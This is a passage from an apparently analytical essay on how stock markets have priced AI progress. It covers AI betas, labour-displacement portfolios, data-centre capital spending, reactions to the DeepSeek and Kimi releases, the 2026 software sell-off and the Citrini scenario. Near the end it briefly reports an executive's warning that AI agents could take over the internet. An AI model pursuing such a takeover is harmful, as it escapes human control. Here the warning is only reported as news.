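In support, the paper notes that the S&P 500 is expensive relative to its dividends and that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. It acknowledges that this comparison is imperfect, since the Nasdaq contains many companies that have little to do with AI, the S&P 500 contains many that do, and some of the rise reflects higher earnings. The model's price levels are also far too low. Its whole market trades at about 15 times dividends, whereas the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times dividends in May 2026 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment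 Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

Even if the model's prices matched actual prices perfectly, that would not show that investors are pricing in the singularity, because investors who were merely optimistic about AI dividends would pay the same prices. An investor in Chen's model who ignored the singularity but expected AI dividends to grow by 8.7 percent a year forever, instead of 2 percent, would also pay 26.5 times dividends.

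Future returns are more informative. People accept a poor average return on insurance because it pays when they need it. In the 1 percent example, AI shares return about 7.3 percent a year on average, including the rare windfalls, compared with 9.9 percent for other shares. If AI shares are instead risky bets that do well when investors are already prosperous, they should return more than other shares.

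Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *AI Premium*, supply the relevant evidence. A September version of the paper has the title *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, and the figures here come from it. They obtained data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than four hundred AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. For each week from January 2024 to April 2026, they combined the growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users into one measure of growth in AI use. They then estimated for each American share

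return = alpha + AI beta × growth in AI use + market beta × market return + other news

The AI beta measures how strongly a share tends to rise in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast, after allowing for the market. Borri and colleagues re-estimated it every week from the latest 13 weeks of data. Because 13 observations are very few for estimating three coefficients, any single company's beta is unreliable, so the researchers sorted the shares by beta into five groups of about 680 and compared the groups' returns over the following week.

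The group with the highest AI betas returned 0.44 percent a week more than a safe asset, and the group with the lowest returned 0.16 percent a week less than the safe asset. The difference of 0.60 percentage points has a standard error of 0.21. (A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance alone.) The table gives this and several other comparisons between the two groups.

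| High-beta minus low-beta shares | Difference in return (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each week, large companies counting for more | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Each week, all companies counting equally | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Each week, with betas adjusted for chip shares | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Weeks without a frontier release | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Three days around 29 frontier releases | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| Three days around 36 other releases | 0.29 | 0.33 |

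Shares that rise with AI use have earned more than other shares, the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts. Borri and colleagues interpret the difference as a reward for risk. A new technology moves profits between companies in ways that investors cannot fully diversify away, so they want compensation for holding the companies most affected.

That interpretation is hard to accept in full, because 0.60 points a week is more than 30 percent a year, and no ordinary risk earns investors that much for long. More probably, AI use and AI progress kept surprising investors during these two years, and high-beta shares gained each time. If so, past returns do not show what investors expected. The authors acknowledge that revised expectations may explain part of the difference.

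They examined this using the releases of new models, counting Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as frontier providers, a wider group than the four frontier labs in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample. From the day before a frontier release to the day after, high-beta shares returned 1.09 percentage points more than low-beta ones, after adjusting for the market. Around releases by other companies, such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba, the estimated difference was 0.29 points, and the true difference could easily be zero.

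The gap between the estimates for the two kinds of release is 0.80 points, with a standard error of about 0.59 if the estimates are independent, so chance could explain it. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, reduces the frontier estimate to 0.61 points, with a standard error of 0.38. As with bond yields, part of the movement came before the release, with high-beta shares starting to outperform several days earlier.

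Borri and colleagues also removed the weeks that contained a frontier release. The weekly difference fell to 0.34 points but remained distinguishable from zero, which they take as evidence that surprises don't explain all of it. The result is equally good evidence that surprises explain a large part of it, because the removed weeks were only about a quarter of the sample yet must have supplied more than half of the total difference in returns. Surprises may also explain some of what remains, since AI news does not arrive only on release dates.

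The data therefore cannot rule out an insurance effect. In Chen's example the effect is 2.6 percentage points a year, or 0.05 a week, which is about a quarter of the standard error. Detecting it at that level of noise would take around 150 years of returns. The sample also ends in March 2026, before the decline late in the year, so it contains few disappointments with which to test whether high-beta shares did well only because the news was good.

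Another difficulty is that a high AI beta does not identify the companies most people would call AI companies. In the S&P 500, AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, has the highest AI beta, and the vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest. The chip designer AMD has one of the most negative betas, and the average for high-technology companies is close to zero. Chen's theory concerns companies whose dividends jump when AI displaces workers, and some of those could have low AI betas.

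Policy might provide a sharper test of whether investors buy AI shares as insurance or out of optimism. In Chen's model, a credible promise to tax the private owners of AI and give the money to everyone else lowers the price of listed AI shares, because households need less insurance. Optimists would have much less reason to sell, as long as the tax spared the listed companies' own profits.

### Firms whose workers AI could replace

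Chen's argument holds only if shareholders gain when workers lose. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) studied that connection directly in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, using the release of ChatGPT. They used an AI model to judge which work tasks generative AI could affect, combined the scores into a measure for each occupation, and calculated how exposed each company's workforce was. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, the researchers scored 19,265 tasks and found 14 percent directly exposed and another 22 percent indirectly exposed.

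They then formed an "Artificial-Minus-Human" portfolio, which bought shares in companies with highly exposed workforces and sold short those with little exposure. It gained about 5 percent in the two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A later version, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues' *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (2024), reports a gain of 0.44 percent a day, which compounds to about 4.5 percent over ten trading days.

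A small expected saving on wages could explain a gain of that size. If a company pays $600 million a year in wages and earns $100 million in profit, a permanent saving of $5 million a year, less than 1 percent of the wage bill, raises its profit by 5 percent, and its value by about the same if it can keep the saving. Competition may force it to pass some of the saving on to customers, so investors may have expected larger savings than this.

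Rising shares could also mean that investors expected AI to make workers more productive without replacing them. To test this, the researchers asked whether the exposed tasks were core parts of a job or supplementary ones. AI that translates threatens a translator's job, while AI that handles the invoices leaves the translator more time to translate. Evidence on companies' hiring and profitability after the release suggested that AI was replacing workers. The gains were larger at companies with more data of their own, and they were separate from any effect of AI on companies' products. *AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2024) reports effects in every industry, not only technology.

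AI can help a company as an employer while hurting it as a seller. A software firm may need fewer programmers but also lose customers who no longer need its software, a fear that became prominent in the software sell-off of 2026. The early results mainly concern the effect on companies as employers.

This is the best evidence that investors expect some companies to profit at their workers' expense. Higher expected profits are enough to explain the rise, so it does not show that anyone bought the shares as insurance. The evidence also depends on a single event. The two weeks after ChatGPT's release included a US inflation report and a Federal Reserve meeting, either of which could have helped companies that employ many office workers more than those that employ few.

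Different measures of exposure also disagree. Borri and colleagues translated their AI betas into scores for occupations and compared them with the task-based scores from Eisfeldt and colleagues, which explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation. The companies whose staff AI could replace are mostly not the companies whose shares rise when AI use grows, so a claim that markets reward "AI exposure" means little unless it specifies which kind.

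### What the spending on data centres implies

Companies' spending, like their share prices, is evidence of what people with money at stake expect. Wachter and Wachter looked at what technology companies spend on buildings and equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion, about 2.4 percent of US economic output. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of output in the late 1990s. Such spending would ruin the companies if profits failed to grow, so Wachter and Wachter asked how much more productive AI must have become to justify it.

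They assume that the five companies were merely replacing worn-out equipment in 2022. If a quarter wears out each year, $155 billion of replacement implies a stock worth $620 billion. Now suppose that AI becomes X times as productive, so that the companies want X times as much equipment. Between 2024 and 2027 they must replace a quarter of the old stock, pay for the expansion, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three further years:

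total spending / 620 = 0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X

Total spending over the four years is $2,452 billion, which includes an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. Solving for X gives about 2.7.

AI made up roughly 3 percent of economic output before the boom, so multiplying it by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. That gain is modest next to talk of a singularity, but much larger than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

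The higher figures in the paper come from an assumption about what happens next. Wachter and Wachter give AI a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so it is not an estimate from the spending. There is then a 25 percent chance of no further boom, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. With two, AI is about 19 times as productive as before 2024, and GDP gains an extra 58 percentage points by 2030, according to the abstract. (The introduction puts the same scenario at about 40 points.)

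The estimate of the chance of a boom after 2030 comes from share prices. The S&P 500 trades at 94 times dividends, which is a dividend yield of about 1.06 percent. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A boom raises AI productivity by 169 percent, so a chance of about 4 percent each year that one occurs would produce that growth on average.

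This calculation is rough, as they acknowledge. It attributes all the expected growth of 500 companies' dividends to AI booms. If dividends would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, the implied chance of a boom falls to about 3 percent. Many American companies also return money to shareholders by buying back their own shares, which makes the dividend look small and the implied growth look large. The required return of 8 percent is also an assumption, and under the formula D / (r − g), a lower required return would explain the same price with less growth.

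The estimate of 2.7 has different weaknesses. It reflects what the companies' managers believe, and they can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that telecommunications companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who never came. Competing companies may also build too much, because each hopes to win a market that only one of them can have. Calculating the boom separately for each company gives 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, and the companies cannot all be right about the same technology unless they expect very different shares of the gains. If spending in 2026 and 2027 is a fifth lower than forecast, the overall estimate falls to about 2.3.

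The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) measured companies' attitudes to AI from what executives told investors on quarterly calls, and found that all the growth in capital and research spending came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This spending is good evidence that their managers expect a great deal from AI. But less optimistic managers can act on their doubts only by not building data centres, and total spending does not include the investments they decided against.

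If the estimates are right, they weaken the argument that low interest rates rule out rapid growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the economy grows by about 7 percent a year on average in the long run, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, so people keep saving in case the next one never arrives. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points, so share prices are lower than the same expected profits would otherwise support.

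## How shares react to rival models and fears of displacement

Shares that tend to rise with AI use gained around the average frontier release, but we can't tell much from that average about which companies lose when a strong competitor appears. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) measured share prices around the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best of their day. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent and the Nasdaq 100 about 3 percent each time, but different companies' shares fell the most.

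| Change in price (percent) | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Main US semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1 |

### Cheaper AI and one more competitor

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for R1 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported that training the model underlying R1 had cost $5.576 million, not counting earlier research. The Stanford AI Index put the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 at $170 million. Later analysts doubted DeepSeek's figure, but if it was even roughly right, AI companies might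 need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Shares in Nvidia, which sells the chips, fell 17 percent, while those of Meta, a buyer, rose slightly.

Cheaper models do not necessarily reduce spending on chips. If the computing needed for a task falls by 90 percent, spending halves if people use AI five times as much, but doubles if they use it twenty times as much. Investors who sold Nvidia because models had become cheaper were betting that use would not grow fast enough to make up the difference.

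Kimi K3 brought no comparable news about costs. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 needed unusually many tokens to reach an answer. Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. Taboga concludes that investors had learned of one more credible supplier at existing prices, which is bad news mainly for labs that sell little besides models. Zhipu had the best-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also run AI labs but have large other businesses, and their shares hardly fell or even rose.

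This explains the direction of the moves better than their size. K3 cost more than three times as much to run as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and was about five times slower, so customers who had chosen Zhipu for price or speed had no reason to switch. Small losses at the larger companies also don't show that their labs are safe from competition, because if an AI lab makes up 5 percent of a company's value and loses a third of its own value, the company's shares fall by less than 2 percent.

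Taboga treats all these figures as descriptions of what happened, not estimates of what the models caused. They are raw price changes, and he chose the dates partly from market commentary. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip makers more generally and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news could have deepened the falls or hidden part of them, so the effect of the releases could be smaller or larger than the figures.

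A rough adjustment for the market sharpens the contrast. Suppose Nvidia has a beta of 2, so that a 1.5 percent fall in the S&P 500 normally takes 3 percent off its shares. Its abnormal return is then −14 percent around R1 and only −1.6 percent around K3, and the K3 figure could easily be noise. The adjustment also removes some of the effect, because the fall in AI shares helped pull the market down.

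### Why the DeepSeek reaction came late

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost more market value than any US company ever had in a day. DeepSeek had published its training cost a month earlier, on 27 December 2024. The quality and prices of its R1 model were public on 20 January, when the model was released, so American investors had four trading days to react before the fall. Nusca (2025) pointed out in a Fortune newsletter the day after the fall that the magazine had covered DeepSeek the week before.

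Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and outside analyses of R1 to circulate. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's US app store, according to The Kashmir Monitor. Outside analyses gave investors a sensible reason to revise valuations, because DeepSeek's claims about its own costs needed checking. The app's popularity was a much poorer reason, since downloads are evidence that people like a product but not of how many chips it took to build. It therefore seems likely that many investors hadn't thought about DeepSeek until it became famous.

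Even an investor who understood the implications immediately might have hesitated to bet against Nvidia, because nobody knew on 21 January that the bet would pay off within a week.

The delay also means that an event study can miss the market's reaction. For R1, a window that runs from the day before the release to the day after ends before Nvidia's shares start to fall.

Taboga shows that demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later. Traffic through OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of this traffic going to the closed models of the four leading US labs fell from 64 to 23 percent, but their use still grew nearly fortyfold. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing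 capacity to serve everyone.

Reinicke, in *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, judged the sell-off by what happened afterwards. Investors who sold because they believed chip demand would shrink were wrong. But the 17 percent fall on 27 January 2025 may still have been reasonable, because investors could not know then whether use would grow fivefold or a hundredfold. Revenue might also have grown even faster if AI companies had faced no cheap competition.

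### The software sell-off of early 2026

The investors who sold Nvidia feared that AI would need less equipment. A year later, investors sold software shares because they feared displacement risk, the risk that AI would do software companies' work. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), these shares had already begun to fall in the second half of 2025, and they fell faster after a series of announcements by Anthropic.

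On 27 January 2026 Anthropic gave a webinar on how service companies could use Claude Code, its programming agent. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) lists the webinar among the dates when investors learned what AI agents could do. On Friday 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins for another agent, Claude Cowork, that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. A sell-off in data analytics and software stocks deepened the following Tuesday, 3 February, and some investors blamed the plug-ins (Reuters, *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026).

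Shares in RELX and Wolters Kluwer, two European companies with large legal-information businesses, fell first that day, and Canada's Thomson Reuters followed. According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, the plug-ins threatened the company's software for automating lawyers' work more than its legal database. But investors already had doubts about Thomson Reuters before the plug-ins arrived. Its shares had lost nearly half their value in a year, and National Bank of Canada had cut its target price for the stock from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week.

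The fear then spread to other industries. On Thursday 12 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent and the Nasdaq composite 2 percent as investors sold shares in companies they thought AI might hurt, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026). AppLovin, which has the highest AI beta in the S&P 500, lost nearly a fifth of its value. A stock's tendency to rise with AI use evidently does not protect it on a day when investors are looking for companies that AI could replace.

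### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February, a small firm called Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay of about 7,000 words written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's article of the same name, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, AI agents become good enough in 2026 to replace many office workers. Companies lay people off and spend the higher profits on more AI. Share prices climb until October 2026. But the workers who lost their jobs, or took worse-paid ones, spend less, which hurts consumer businesses and then the financial system. By June 2028, unemployment stands at 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

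Eisfeldt and colleagues found that after the release of ChatGPT, investors bid up companies whose workers AI could replace. In the Citrini scenario, each company gains from its own layoffs, but total profits fall because the dismissed workers were also customers. This could happen, but layoffs alone would not cause it. Suppose companies cut their total wage bill by $100 billion and the dismissed workers spend $80 billion less. Companies as a group are still $20 billion better off. Their total profits fall only if other people cut back too, for example if workers who still have jobs become frightened and save an extra $50 billion. The scenario therefore depends on a wider panic or a credit crisis, which makes it less likely than the layoffs alone.

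On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell more than 1 percent and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 percent. Delivery, payments and software companies did badly, according to The Edge Singapore, and many of the companies that Citrini had named fell. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the security firms CrowdStrike and Zscaler and the monitoring firm Datadog each fell more than 9 percent.

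Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this was the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Other news may also have contributed. IBM fell 13 percent, its worst day in 25 years, after Anthropic promoted Claude Code as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language on which many banks still depend. IBM earns money from the computers that run such programs. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) adds that investors were trying to work out the effect of changes in US tariffs.

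The timing raises further doubt about the essay's influence. It had been public since Sunday, yet Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted with some surprise that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose. Investors may have needed the morning to read the essay or to see that others were reading it, or the other news may have contributed more to the decline that followed.

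Even if the essay caused the whole fall in the index, few investors can have believed it. If the scenario would take 38 percent off share prices, a 1 percent fall implies that its probability rose by only about 2.6 percentage points. The 38 percent is measured from a future peak, so the loss from February's prices would be smaller and the implied probability somewhat higher, but investors value money more in a depression, which makes the implied probability lower. The large losses were at particular companies, and in that respect the day looked more like ordinary displacement risk than fear of a general collapse.

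Some of those losses reversed quickly. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Claude Cowork would connect to products from companies such as Salesforce and LegalZoom, and the chief executive of Thomson Reuters appeared at the event. Thomson Reuters shares rose 11 percent and RELX 5.5 percent, according to the Law Gazette. Two days later the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal of Citrini's essay, accusing Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

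Academic economists were also cautious. The Kent Clark Center asked its finance panel whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services within five years would substantially reduce the current valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Its *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that, weighted by each economist's confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 10 percent agreed, 21 percent disagreed and 8 percent strongly disagreed. Panellist Anil Kashyap objected that the Citrini scenario has large organisations changing far faster than they plausibly could.

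The poll is only indirect evidence about the sell-off. It asked about companies that employ many office workers, whereas investors were mostly selling shares in companies that supply such employers with software and information. A law firm, for example, could prosper with fewer staff while its software supplier went bankrupt.

### An event study of the COBOL announcement

Gong examined the returns of 31 companies over the days around 24 February, when reports of IBM's fall were circulating. Eight of them, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle, earn money from maintaining or replacing old computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may use such systems. The other seven are software and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, and their average return is the benchmark. The table gives the average abnormal returns in percent.

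| Period | Eight vendors | Sixteen financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 February | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| 23–25 February | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| 19–27 February | −7.6 | −4.8 |

The vendors lost 6.4 percent relative to the benchmark over the three days, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Nearly all of that loss came on 23 February, the day before Gong's event date. Investors were reacting to Citrini and to tariffs that day. IBM's 13 percent fall alone accounts for roughly 1.6 points of the vendors' average loss, before any adjustment for the benchmark.

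The benchmark includes Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, which investors were selling throughout these months for fear of AI. The 6.4 percent is therefore how much worse the vendors did than other companies under threat, and their full loss could have been larger. The standard error is probably too small, because eight similar companies falling on the same day provide much less evidence than eight separate events would.

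Two findings cast doubt on whether investors carefully worked out who would lose from cheaper COBOL conversion. Gong scored each company by how often its official filings used terms such as "mainframe" and "legacy code", but the score did not reliably predict which shares fell further. Shares in the banks and insurers also fell, although these companies should have gained from cheaper modernisation. Gong presents the study as an exploratory illustration, which seems right.

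Results on other dates were mixed. Around the webinar of 27 January, the vendors' shares lost about 2.2 percent. Around 5 March, when Anthropic published a study of AI's effect on jobs, the vendors' shares hardly moved, but the financial companies' shares lost about 3.1 percent.

### Displacement, overreaction or old news

Investors learned little on the days when shares fell most. Anthropic had given a webinar on modernising old financial systems with Claude Code in August 2025, six months before IBM's worst day in a generation. The plug-ins had been available since the Friday before the Tuesday sell-off. The Citrini essay was a story based on facts that were already public.

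An essay can still give investors a good reason to change their minds, because working out what public facts imply takes effort and its author may have done it better than they did. But if prices moved because Citrini had thought harder about public information, then prices had not fully reflected that information before. That would be a problem for the version of the efficient market hypothesis that covers public information, much as the delayed reaction to DeepSeek was.

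Investors had real developments to worry about. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests in which a model calls outside software, a sign that it is working as an agent, rose from 8.5 percent of OpenRouter traffic in September 2025 to 45 percent in February 2026. The paper also cites Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse around the release of the Cowork plug-ins. Investors apparently distinguished between companies, at least roughly.

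The same paper tests whether share prices contain information about displaced workers. It estimates an "agentic beta", a version of the AI beta based only on the use of AI agents, for 1,784 listed companies and then counts their job advertisements. Companies whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher had 2.1 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2 percent lower over nine.

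The researchers ran a second test around the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, using betas estimated beforehand. Until then, job advertisements had grown at similar rates at companies with higher and lower betas. Over the following six months, growth was 4.7 percent lower at companies with a beta one standard deviation higher. The difference was concentrated in junior jobs, and the researchers found no fall in advertised wages.

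This is reasonably good evidence that investors can identify some effects of AI on employment before they appear in hiring data. Companies with high agentic betas are those whose shares rise as agents spread, so investors seem to expect them to benefit while hiring fewer people. The sell-off reflected a different fear, that software companies would lose their customers, and the result does not show that investors were right about which ones would.

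By 11 March a widely held software fund had risen 14 percent from its level on 23 February. It then fell again, closing on 10 April at its lowest since November 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). War in the Middle East had broken out in the meantime, so the second fall may not have been due to AI. Reuters' *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI's grip* (2026) reports that the fund was still down 12.2 percent for the year by 18 May.

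The S&P 500's software and services index, a slightly different group, lost more than 26 percent between late January and its low in April. By 6 October it was up 5 percent for the year. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, quotes analysts who thought the fear of AI disruption was greater than the evidence justified. Herbert (2026), in *Software company shares survive the AI decline*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic by Al Bayan, reports that software shares were slightly down for the year in late November, after a wider fall in technology shares.

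Results varied widely among the companies in the index. CrowdStrike, which lost more than 9 percent on the day after the Citrini essay, was up 72 percent for the year by late November, because companies were spending heavily on protection against AI-assisted attacks. Investors who sold it in February had misjudged the direction of AI's effect. But Salesforce and Adobe were still down more than 30 percent, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was down 58 percent. The fall in the sector as a whole seems to have been an overreaction, but for some companies the fear has lasted too long to dismiss as a panic over a story.

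Analysts often cite strong profits as proof that the fear was exaggerated. Forecasts of the software sector's earnings growth for 2026 rose from 13.8 percent at the end of March to 20.6 percent in October. This would be more convincing if investors had been worried about 2026. A basket of software shares compiled by Goldman Sachs traded at 22 times expected earnings in March, compared with an average of 52 over the previous decade. If companies pay out all their earnings, which grow steadily, the ratio is

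price / earnings = 1 / (r − g + h)

where r is the return that investors require, g is the growth of earnings and h is the yearly chance that AI wipes out the business. A ratio of 52 implies that r − g is about 1.9 percent if h is zero. To bring the ratio down to 22, h has to be about 2.6 percent a year, or 23 percent over ten years.

Higher interest rates or slower expected growth could explain part of the same fall, so 2.6 percent is closer to an upper estimate than a measurement. Still, a modest yearly risk can more than halve a valuation without affecting this year's profits. At 52 times earnings, only about 9 percent of a company's value comes from the next five years, so good results in 2026 are compatible with a well-founded fear about the 2030s. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects a more serious test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding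 a bigger threat to traditional software companies.

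## Safety warnings, incidents and the Anthropic prospectus

Investors sold software shares in early 2026 because AI seemed to work too well, but on Monday 14 September they sold shares in chip makers after leaders of AI companies said the technology was advancing too fast to be safe. Over the weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also supported a slowdown.

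The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6 percent that day and the S&P 500 fell 0.5 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Nvidia lost 3.4 percent and Micron, which makes memory chips, lost 5.3 percent. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent.

### Why a slowdown was bad news

CBS News reported that investors worried about whether spending on AI would last. Investors who feared a catastrophe might have welcomed a slowdown, since it is supposed to make AI safer. Shares in suppliers of AI equipment fell hardest in early trading, while shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy that equipment, rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, attributes the difference to investors separating companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it.

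The five largest buyers were expected to spend $755 billion in 2026. If a slowdown cut that by a tenth, suppliers would lose about $75 billion of revenue and the buyers would keep that amount in cash, though they might also earn less from AI later. Much of the effect would therefore be a transfer between listed companies, which helps explain why the indexes fell so little. The S&P 500's technology sector fell 1.7 percent, while communication services, which includes Meta and Alphabet, rose 2.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

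Greater fear of extinction would have lowered the value of every share, but health-care shares rose 1.35 percent that day, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Even if such fear had caused the whole 0.5 percent fall in the index, the perceived chance of extinction would have risen by only about half a percentage point. That would add less than two basis points to the 30-year yield, too little to notice in a week of bad news about inflation. Belief in a real slowdown would also have reduced the fear of extinction and pushed all shares up, so the change in the index could reflect two opposite effects.

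The table gives rough abnormal returns for three US-listed companies, using the S&P 500 as the market. The right betas are uncertain, so it shows results for a low beta and a high one.

| Company | Change in price (percent) | Abnormal return if beta is 1 | Abnormal return if beta is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4 | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| Micron | −5.3 | −4.8 | −4.1 |
| SpaceX | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

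None of these one-day moves is unusual, since chip shares often rise or fall 2 or 3 percent on no particular news. The better evidence is that suppliers' shares fell while those of their biggest customers rose, which is hard to explain by a general drop in investor confidence.

Other news that day was bad for shares too. Saudi Arabia had shut down an important pipeline, and Brent crude oil rose to $105.68 a barrel. The ten-year Treasury yield briefly touched 5 percent, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. But the prospect of higher rates should have hurt Meta and Alphabet as well. Altman had also said in an interview published on Saturday that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which would delay SoftBank's chance to turn its stake into cash. SoftBank's 10.7 percent fall is therefore poor evidence about the slowdown.

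Investors do not seem to have thought a slowdown very likely. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third, an abnormal return of −2.5 percent implies that the probability of one rose by about 7.5 percentage points, or by 5 points if it would halve Nvidia's value. President Trump had played down the need to restrain AI development and said he worried about losing the American lead over China. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

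### Warnings without a slowdown

The previous week had brought warnings about AI but no joint call to slow down. An Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives, and another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Axios asked several analysts and investors whether these warnings mattered to them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" and explained that investors do not ask in meetings whether a company will end civilisation.

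Some of them saw the danger as good for business. If AI is dangerous enough, they reasoned, companies and governments that could once choose whether to buy it will have to buy it to defend themselves against it. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was just what a company wants while pitching to investors before a share sale.

The people Axios interviewed did worry about legal and safety risk. Some thought talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more concerned about an operational failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value. Such a failure would damage the company, but investors could still sell their shares the next day.

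These are the opinions of a handful of professionals and do not measure prices, but together with the sell-off four days later, they suggest that investors pay more attention to how safety concerns might affect spending than to the danger itself. The speakers' positions may also have mattered, since three chief executives acting together could perhaps slow their labs down, which a researcher cannot do. Anthropic had already suggested in June that a slowdown might benefit the world, provided its peers in other countries and at home agreed and somebody could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions that suggestion alongside an old accusation that Anthropic practises "doom marketing", promoting its products by describing them as dangerously good. Investors who accepted the accusation had little reason to sell in June, but in September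 Anthropic's competitors were making the same argument for a slowdown.

### Incidents at companies without a share price

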